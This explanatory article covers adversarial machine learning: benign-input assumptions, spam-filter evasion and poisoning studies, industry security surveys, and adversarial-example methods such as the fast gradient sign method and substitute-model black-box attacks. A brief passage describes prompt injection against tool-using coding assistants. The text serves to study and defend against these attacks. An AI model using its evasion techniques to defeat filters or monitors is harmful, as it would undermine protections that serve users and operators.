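# Security assumptions in machine learning: benign inputs, closed environments and the trade-off between performance and security

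## What a learning system assumes about its environment

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. To block junk mail, for example, an email provider can collect messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate and use an algorithm to find which words go with each label. Image recognition, fraud screening and text generation now largely use the same method.

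Designers of learning systems usually assume that nobody will select data to make the system fail, and that the data it receives in use will resemble its training data. Together, these assumptions are called the optimistic environment model. They are less likely to hold in an open system, which takes inputs, training data or instructions from parties its designers do not control. Protecting an open system often reduces its accuracy or usefulness on ordinary data, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable.

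A mail filter is an open system because anyone who knows an address can send it a message. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning, and therefore the first to be attacked.

### Fitting a model to examples

Each training example is a pair: an input x and its correct label y. For a spam filter, x is a message, usually in the form of a list of the words it contains, and y is "spam" or "legitimate". A classifier is a function that takes x and returns a label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the standard account of how an algorithm picks one. A loss function puts a cost on each answer. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If L(x, y) stands for the classifier's loss on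 input x with correct label y, then its average loss on n training examples is

(1/n) × [L(x₁, y₁) + L(x₂, y₂) + … + L(xₙ, yₙ)].

Training is a search through some family of candidate functions for the one that makes this average as small as possible.

The filters of the early 2000s mostly used a method called naive Bayes. The algorithm counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. "Viagra" gets a large positive weight, and a term from the recipient's work gets a negative one. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message, along with a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights come from the probabilities under which the training messages are most likely, so the counting amounts to a search that minimises a particular loss.

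### Why low training loss should carry over

Low training loss does not by itself make a filter useful. A lookup table that stores every training message with its label has zero training loss but cannot classify a new message. The designer wants a low expected loss, E[L(x, y)], which is the average loss over all the messages the filter might receive. The designer cannot compute this average without the future messages, but two assumptions connect it to the training loss, which the designer can compute.

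Independent sampling is the assumption that examples are drawn from one probability distribution and that no draw affects another. Stationarity is the assumption that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that stationarity lets a designer replace the problem of predicting the future with that of minimising loss over the training set.

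Suppose a finished filter is tested on 10,000 fresh messages with known labels. If the messages are independent draws from one distribution, the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a biased coin whose chance of heads is the filter's true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of messages. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand. Stationarity extends the estimate to tomorrow's messages, because they come from the same distribution.

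The training set needs more care because the algorithm chose the classifier using those same examples. Designers therefore restrict the family of candidate classifiers. If the family is simple enough and the examples numerous enough, training loss is close to expected loss for every candidate at once, including the one chosen.

The theory allows the distribution to have any shape and even to include labelling mistakes, as when a person accidentally marks a legitimate message as spam. But it requires the examples to be drawn independently, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf call "a rather strong assumption". They give the example of drug discovery, where the assumption fails badly even though no one intends any harm. Finding out whether a compound is useful takes expensive laboratory work, so chemists hand-pick the few compounds they test, and the labelled examples do not represent chemical compounds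 in general.

### Benign inputs and a closed environment

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) write in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine learning "has traditionally been developed following the assumption that the environment is benign". By this they mean that inputs during training and use are independent draws from the same distribution. They grant that the assumption has helped people design effective algorithms, but it also implicitly rules out an adversary who changes the distribution at either stage.

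That statement combines two assumptions that can fail separately. The benign-input assumption is that no one chooses inputs or training data to make the system fail. The closed-environment assumption is that the designer knows in advance every kind of input and every party the system will encounter.

A change of camera can violate the assumption of a closed environment even when all inputs are benign. A road-sign classifier trained on one camera's pictures may work poorly on another's, though nobody intended it to. In the extreme case, an input belongs to none of the model's classes. A spammer who pads an advertisement with ordinary words violates the assumption of benign inputs, because the words are chosen to get past the filter. The environment is still closed because the designer knew about spam and spammers, the message belongs to one of the two known classes, and the filter already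 has a weight for every word in it.

The border between the two failures is not sharp, since an advertisement full of office vocabulary could also count as a new kind of input, but they call for different repairs. A designer who hears about the new camera can fix the problem by collecting pictures from it and retraining. If the designer retrains a spam filter, the spammer will look at the new filter and change the message again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) make this point in *Adversarial Classification*. Methods already existed for "concept drift", the gradual change of data over time, but they did not allow the change to depend on the classifier, which is what happens under attack.

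### Average loss and worst-case loss

Expected loss is the wrong yardstick once somebody is choosing the inputs. The usual replacement is a worst-case loss. The two side by side are:

- expected loss: E[L(x, y)]
- worst-case loss: E[max over allowed changes d of L(x + d, y)]

In the second expression, the input x is still drawn at random, but an attacker who sees it then applies the allowed change d that does the most damage. For an image, d might be a slight shift in the brightness of each pixel; for an email, it might be the addition of up to twenty words. Since leaving the input alone is always allowed, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the expected loss. The rules must also exclude changes that alter the correct answer. For example, if someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a classifier that then reports a yield sign has not been fooled.

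Each loss has a matching accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the attack used in the test may not find the most damaging change to an input. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observe that testing gives a lower bound on the number of failures, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

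The allowed changes come from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use much the same division into goal, knowledge and capability. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticise many papers on defences for allowing only tiny changes to a randomly drawn input without naming any real attacker who faces that limit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can make much larger changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will put up with them.

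Many attackers also choose their own starting point, in which case even the outer average in the worst-case formula understates the loss. Suppose a spam filter classifies every message correctly except one particular advertisement, which it lets through and which makes up one in a million natural messages. Its expected loss is 0.000001 and its clean accuracy is 99.9999%. A test on 10,000 random messages has about a 1% chance of including the advertisement. If a spammer finds that advertisement and sends only unaltered copies of it, every copy gets through, and the filter's loss on the spammer's mail is 1, even though the filter hasn't changed since it passed the test.

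Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" to mean an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as one the model handled correctly. The million-to-one figure therefore protects the provider only to the extent that the failure is hard to find. Someone trying natural messages at random would need about a million attempts on average, but the history of spam filtering shows that a directed search can take much less effort.

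### Spam filters from 2004 to 2006

Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004 and work on spam filters, though it is often dated to 2014, when work on image recognition made it famous. By 2004, spammers were misspelling incriminating words and adding innocent ones. Paul Graham, whose writing had done much to establish Bayesian filtering, had argued in 2002 that adding innocent words would fail. He reasoned that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ for each recipient and which a spammer cannot know.

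Dalvi and colleagues tested what happens when a spammer knows how the filter works. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and trained a naive Bayes filter in the ordinary way. In one setting, it missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. When they let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, slightly lower than with no filter at all, because the filter still blocked the 2 legitimate messages.

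A second filter, which took the attacker's best strategy into account, missed only 93 spams under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. This result depended on building knowledge of the attacker's strategy into the filter. When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that had helped the spammer came to count as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and they later became useful again.

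Real spammers know less than this attacker did, and for a while people disputed whether the trick worked. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and noticed that opinions followed commercial interest, with sellers of Bayesian filters calling the attack harmless and their competitors calling it serious. In his own earlier trial, adding random words got 0.04% of messages through. He had more success with feedback, which he got by embedding a remote image that let him detect when a message had been opened. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he found a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

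The choice of filter mattered too. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate, while CRM114 passed none. Because the test used a single original message with very little header information, it is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it usually does.

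The most careful measurements came from Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, who trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

| Attacker's access to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None; words chosen from public text collections | 112 words | 149 words |
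| A few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Over 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail, let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail at the same rate of false alarms. But it was much easier to defeat once the attacker could send test messages, because it gave some words very large weights. Shrinking those weights forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking them further would reduce accuracy when there was no attack. This is an early and fairly clear example of a conflict between performance and security, although two filters are too few to show that the conflict is general.

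Frequent retraining was the only remedy the researchers found effective. The attacks had let through 63% to nearly 100% of the spam that the filters previously blocked, and filters retrained on the attackers' messages blocked about as much as before the attacks. The researchers said they assumed and hoped that a provider can retrain faster than spammers find new words, but the experiment did not establish this.

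In 2005 spammers began to get around word weights by putting the advertisement inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. This broke both assumptions, because the input was hostile and of a kind the designers had not planned for. Filter makers responded by extracting text from the pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. In early 2006 Graham-Cumming surveyed the attacks on word statistics and judged them real but either impractical or possible to defeat. That seems fair for the filters of the time, provided someone kept countering the attacks.

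### The Berkeley classification of attacks

In March 2006 Barreno and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way of sorting attacks that later work still uses. It has three axes. The first is influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished model. The second is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks on one input or a few to indiscriminate attacks for which any error of the right type will do. The third is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The original examples concern the detection of network intrusions; for a spam filter they would look like this:

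| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Teach the filter to pass one particular advertisement | Teach the filter to block a competitor's orders from customers |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Teach the filter to pass some spam, no matter which | Teach the filter to block so much legitimate mail that users switch it off |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Find a wording that gets one particular message through | Find messages to one recipient that the filter wrongly blocks |
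| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Find any spam that gets through | No example in the 2006 paper |

Later authors mostly write "poisoning" for causative attacks and "evasion" for exploratory ones. Five years later, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), a group that included some of the same researchers, added privacy to the scheme as a third kind of harm in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, to cover attackers who use a model's answers to extract confidential information. They also noted that spammers' known attacks were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, like the added words and the misspellings. But Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already demonstrated a causative attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, making a filter unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages.

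The classification also shows a problem with retraining, the best available defense against evasion. A filter that keeps learning from new mail no longer needs strict stationarity, because it can follow slow changes in the data. But the new mail includes whatever spammers send, so they can try to poison the filter each time it retrains. Barreno and colleagues warned that an attacker who does this gradually may be difficult to detect.

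## Why designers assume a benign, closed environment

By 2006, researchers had shown that spammers could easily defeat a filter that learns, but few other users of machine learning acted on this. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they did not secure their machine learning systems. Many interviewees knew little about the attacks. But even designers who know about them have reasons to assume a benign, closed environment, beginning with the way they measure progress.

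### What the usual tests reward

Developers usually judge a model by its score on held-out data, labelled examples that they set aside before training. A benchmark is a shared version of this test, with a fixed dataset and scoring rule so that anyone can compare models. If a new model classifies 9,550 of 10,000 held-out images correctly and the old one got 9,500 right, its developers can immediately report a gain of half a percentage point.

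This test does not measure security. Two models with identical outputs on the test set get the same score, even if an attacker could easily fool one and not the other. If protecting the new model meant losing its gain on those 50 images, its score would fall even though it had become more secure.

Two other common scores, F1 and AUC, have the same limitation because they use only the held-out examples. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant items that the model flags). AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one.

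Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found that they typically relied on such scores. Only one had tested a model for weakness to attack before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. One interviewee promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model, but the tests that other teams described looked for accidental problems, such as negative numbers, very large numbers and unfamiliar formats.

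Measuring robust accuracy could reveal a gain in security, but the result is only as reliable as the attack used in the test. Mink and colleagues note that many early defences kept accuracy about level but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. A manager weighing half a point of accuracy against a reported gain in security therefore has a fairly reliable figure for accuracy, but a better attack may overturn the security result.

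Project goals also tended to leave out security. Only one interviewee, who worked on defence intelligence, could recall being assigned a task that considered attacks on the model. Several interviewees expected resistance to any defence that reduced accuracy, particularly in finance, where errors directly cost money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could bring down the whole project. Mink and colleagues recruited interviewees through the freelancing site Upwork and did not aim for a representative sample, so the interviews show how evaluation can lead people to overlook security but not how often this happens.

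### What openness adds

A designer could avoid many attacks by closing the system to outsiders, but outsiders often supply much of its value. Lowd and Meek's spam filters, for example, depended on labels from Hotmail users. A provider that refused its users' labels would shut out spammers posing as users, but it would have to pay people to label mail and would probably retrain its filters more slowly.

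Scraping, the automatic collection of material from websites, involves a similar trade-off. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees scraped online shops for a system that monitored and predicted e-commerce. Scraping yields far more data than staff could gather by hand, but any shop can change the content of its own pages.

Companies may overlook the access outsiders have to training data through public sources, because nobody outside can change the company's own copy. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Among those who said outsiders had no access to their training data, about 42% took some of it from public sources, and 17% took at least half of it from them.

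Learning from users keeps a system current without anyone assembling new training data. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it train on its conversations there to learn how people talked. Users sent Tay abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful messages too (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*).

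A product with a public interface has to be open to outsiders. A comment filter, for example, is useful only if people can submit comments. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner whose users tried different comments to learn what would trigger the abuse and spam models, then shared what they found so that others could get past the models. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that 32.8% of respondents let outsiders both submit inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access. About 16% allowed unlimited queries.

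Tool access is the newest of these trade-offs. A programming assistant built on a language model is more useful if it can run commands, because it can then test the code it writes. But it also reads files and web pages written by strangers, which may contain prompt injections, text that the model wrongly obeys as instructions. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites the security organisation OWASP, which ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. When a model has tools, injected text can give an attacker access to functions that run commands on other systems.

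These cases show that openness can improve a system, but the surveys recorded how open systems were and did not measure how much they gained from it. The gain must vary a good deal. Of the respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data, 47% used no public data. Companies with more AI experience also tended to use less public data, perhaps because they had built up their own.

### Who pays when a system fails

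*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives the general argument for why firms release insecure systems. Anderson blamed bad incentives at least as much as missing technology. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and customers who have built their work around one find it expensive to switch. The first firm to attract a large following may keep the market for years, and a firm that delays its release to fix security flaws may lose it. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational in such markets.

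Buyers do little to correct this if they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. In an example Anderson borrowed from the economist George Akerlof, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software firm that pays for security its customers cannot see has the same problem as the owners of good cars.

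Security testing can also provide little protection for the effort. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the one the attacker found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but its stated rates lead to the lower figures.) The defender does better when one repair removes many bugs.

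Anderson's best evidence concerns who bears the loss from fraud. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, but a shortage of money or technology would not explain this pattern.

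Data suppliers, model developers and deployers often split responsibility for a machine learning system. A data supplier may lose nothing, or even gain, when a model fails. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey reported that a partner firm's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work.

The developer of a model is also not always the one who deploys it. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took a model from a third party and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on their own data. If the original model has a hidden flaw, the deployer and its customers bear the loss first. By Anderson's argument, the developer has little reason to spend heavily on looking for flaws unless customers can detect them or hold the developer liable.

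Deployers tend to assume that someone else has already dealt with security. All but 2 of the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed built their systems with ready-made toolkits or bought machine learning as a service. Many security analysts expected toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to resist attacks on models, perhaps because large companies had released them. One customer of a machine-learning service said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

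The UK science department (DSIT) and the Home Office surveyed 2,112 businesses for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Only 15% had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses had. Better information would not always change a business's decision. A manager at one medium-sized business pointed out that a new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, but the business adopted it anyway.

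Anderson's argument implies that a bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records and covers fraud losses itself should protect the detector better than a firm that can pass those losses on to others. None of these surveys compares the two kinds of firm, so they illustrate the argument for machine learning but don't test it.

### Ignorance, neglect or judgement

Designers may leave a model unprotected because they don't know about the attacks, never get round to defending against them, or think an attack is unlikely. Kumar and colleagues found signs of all three among 28 organisations. Only 5 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, even though 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main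 worries were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Ignorance only partly explains the lack of protection. Nearly half of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not known about attacks on machine learning, but 20 had no defence in place, so most of those who did know were also unprotected. They described short deadlines, expensive specialists and nobody clearly in charge of securing the model.

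For Grosse and colleagues, 139 practitioners estimated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) rated it low or very low, and 17.2% rated it high or very high. Respondents who considered a particular attack irrelevant to their work gave reasons, which the researchers sorted and counted:

| Reason for considering the attack irrelevant | Poisoning | Evasion |
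|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack does not fit this use of the model | 9 | 10 |
| Nobody would be motivated to attack | 8 | 7 |
| A defence is already in place | 5 | 4 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

Most of these reasons are considered and specific to a particular system, as one would expect if respondents were making a deliberate judgement. Organisations also had more protective measures, such as incident response plans, when respondents had seen an attack before or thought one likely. This also fits a deliberate judgement, although people who already work on security may notice more threats.

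Some of the judgements rested on mistakes. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, whose company offered its models through a public interface, thought an attacker would need to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. But an attacker can often construct them just by sending inputs to the interface. In the 2022 survey, five people dismissed evasion for reasons that concerned training data, although evasion targets a finished model. It is hard to say whether such people have weighed the risk or are unaware of it.

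Respondents also had little evidence about how common attacks were. Although 17.3% said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems, only five replies described an attack on the model itself. Two of these concerned driverless cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. These low numbers could mean that attacks are rare or that few companies would notice one.

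In 2022, respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. But in the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that knowledge of AI security had no influence on how much access a system gave outsiders. The two results do not conflict, because the respondents may not have decided on that access themselves.

Neglect and deliberate judgement are harder to tell apart. A designer who never found time for security can say afterwards that an attack was unlikely, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the designer believed this beforehand. To separate the two, researchers would need to record designers' beliefs about the risk before the designers set their budgets.

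### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newest surveys show much more attention to the security of AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Most of those with a process repeated the assessment periodically.

Part of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The World Economic Forum's latest survey had 804 qualified respondents, mostly questioned in September 2025, compared with 321 for the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). The respondents included senior executives and public-sector security leaders, who probably work for better-protected organisations than most.

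The British survey by DSIT and the Home Office, which covers ordinary businesses, found a lower figure. Of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. The 24% probably understates how common these practices are among businesses that use AI, because those only considering it had nothing to secure yet.

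Awareness may still depend on training in security. Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. But they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Their two tests for a security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, while the two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056. With so few people, 0.056 is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to show a real difference between the two kinds of background.

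Ignorance of the risk has become a less convincing explanation, at least for large organisations. In the World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But the figures do not show how far practice has changed since 2020, because Kumar and colleagues asked organisations whether they secured their own machine-learning systems, whereas the Forum asked whether they assessed AI tools before deployment. A company could check where a chatbot stores customer data and count that as a security assessment without ever testing whether a stranger's message can make the chatbot misbehave.

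## When an attacker chooses the inputs

To find out whether an attacker can make a model misclassify inputs or otherwise make errors, a developer has to search for inputs that cause errors, as an attacker would. Early attacks on spam filters involved searching through lists of words. With an image classifier, one short calculation can find a change to all the pixels at once that causes an error.

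### The parts of an attack

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* uses the example of a self-driving car that reads road signs. A camera photographs a sign, and software turns the picture into an array of numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each type of sign, and the car brakes or keeps driving depending on the result.

The attacker starts with a picture of a stop sign and a limit on how much it may change. A common limit for images, the max norm, lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount ε, so that a person still recognises the sign. Another limit restricts the number of pixels that change. For malware, the altered file must usually still run and do its damage.

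In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker searches for a change within the limit that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "yield", and searches for a change within the limit that lowers the loss on that label.

Whether the wrong label causes harm depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A car that relies only on the classifier may drive past the stop sign, while one that also checks a map of known stop signs may still brake.

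The search is easiest with white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can run a copy of it. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work from the model's outputs or from a different model.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a very fast white-box attack from the simplest kind of classifier. Suppose a linear model gives each picture the score

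s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the n pixel values and the w's and b are numbers learned in training. The model answers "stop" if the score is positive and "yield" if it is negative.

If the attacker adds dᵢ to each pixel value xᵢ, the score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. Each term depends on the change to only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each change separately. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. The score then falls by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), which equals ε × m × n if m is the average size of a weight.

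For a picture of a stop sign, the loss rises as the score falls. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases, so its entries have the opposite signs to the weights. The attacker's best altered picture is therefore

x + ε·sign(gradient),

where "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method.

To see the effect of many dimensions, suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that ε is 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. The table compares the attacker's changes with random ones of the same size:

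| Input | Pixel values | Fall in score, chosen changes | Typical shift, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single value | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Small grey image (28 × 28) | 784 | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| Colour image (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.027 |

If the colour image starts with a score of 5, a logistic model gives "stop" a probability of 99.3%. The attack lowers the score to −5.5 and the probability to 0.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it.

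A real model with more inputs tends to have smaller weights, so the total may grow more slowly than the table suggests. But when the weights are equal in size, chosen changes have √n times the effect of random ones, whatever that size is. For the colour image, this factor is 388, so a developer who tests a model with ordinary camera noise could easily miss the weakness.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits because the original images are almost pure black and white.

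A neural network is not linear, so the attacker approximates its loss as linear near the original picture: L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + d·gradient, where d is a small change to the picture x and y is its label. Attacks using this approximation made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the same kind of network on randomly perturbed digits made little difference, leaving its error rate under attack at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise.

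A single large step can miss when the loss curves sharply, so attackers often take several small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and pulling the picture back whenever it leaves the allowed range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the two approaches on 1,000 pictures and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. One step fooled the classifier on 49.2% of the pictures, and ten smaller steps under the same overall limit fooled it on 99.6%.

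Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks behave too much like linear models. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and if this explanation is right, a picture and an attacker's altered version of it should usually lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different pieces, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The fast gradient sign method, an attack based on the linear explanation, works well in practice, but this does not prove that the explanation is correct.

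*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) also explains adversarial examples as the sum of many small effects, but places those effects in the network's internal features rather than in the pixels. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with one target feature, and the effects add up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, the evidence was only indirect and covered only the effect of training.

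### Attacks without access to the model

A provider can keep a model's parameters secret and let outsiders only submit inputs. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still learn from the model's outputs. If the interface returns numerical scores, the attacker can change one pixel slightly, measure how much the score changes, and so estimate one entry of the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Wang and colleagues call these score-based and decision-based attacks. Both can take many queries, which the provider may notice.

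An attacker can save queries by training a substitute, a model that imitates the target. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* describes how this would work for road signs. The attacker photographs a few signs of each type, submits the pictures to the target and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. The substitute's gradients show which changes to the pictures would affect its answers most. The attacker makes those changes, submits the new pictures for labelling and retrains the substitute. After enough rounds, the substitute's answers resemble the target's, and the attacker can run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Researchers have used black-box strategies of this kind against commercial services from Google and Amazon.

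The last step works because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. In one comparison of five kinds of model that classify handwritten digits, the share of examples that transferred ranged from under 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. Decision trees and neural networks, for instance, learn different boundaries from the same data.

Better methods have made transfer much more dependable. Wang and colleagues created adversarial examples on ResNet-50 alone and measured how often other systems misclassified them:

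| Method used on the substitute | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 54.6% | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| Ten smaller steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| OPS, the best in its category | 98.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

VGG-16 is an image classifier of the same general type as ResNet-50, while ViT has a very different structure. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. The ten-step attack almost always fooled the substitute model, but it transferred to the other models less well than a single-step attack because it exploited quirks they did not share. OPS uses many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the picture, so the change it makes depends less on any one model's quirks. These tests allowed fairly large changes, up to 16 of the 255 steps of brightness, and a tighter limit would probably lower the attacks'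 success rates.

### What tests and proofs can establish

Suppose a developer attacks a model on 10,000 test pictures and finds changes that make it misclassify 3,000 of them. Robust accuracy is then at most 70%, and it could be lower, because a better attack might succeed on 2,000 more. The developer cannot rule this out by trying every possible change. Even if an attacker may only raise or lower each pixel of a 28 × 28 image by one step of brightness or leave it alone, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible changes, or about 10³⁷⁴.

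A model's average failure rate under attack can also hide large differences between inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted hard cases in a model's training data by mislabelling pictures close to the boundary between two classes, and trained the model to resist attacks. They then searched for small changes to these pictures that would make the model return the original label. When 1% of the training pictures were planted cases, the search succeeded on 91.10% of those the model had learned, compared with 36.82% for an attack on ordinary pictures. The higher figure is not an estimate for hard cases that occur naturally, because the original label was the correct one and may have been easier to restore for that reason.

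Formal verification instead proves that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer. For a linear model, the formula behind the attack can also be used for the proof. In the earlier example, if ε is reduced to 0.003, the attacker can lower the colour image's score by at most 4.5. The score starts at 5, so the label cannot change.

A verifier for a neural network can start with the range of values each pixel may take and calculate, layer by layer, the range each unit may take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. These ranges are usually too wide because the calculation ignores how the units depend on one another, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. If a verifier proves 40% of test pictures safe and the best known attack breaks 30%, robust accuracy is between 40% and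 70%.

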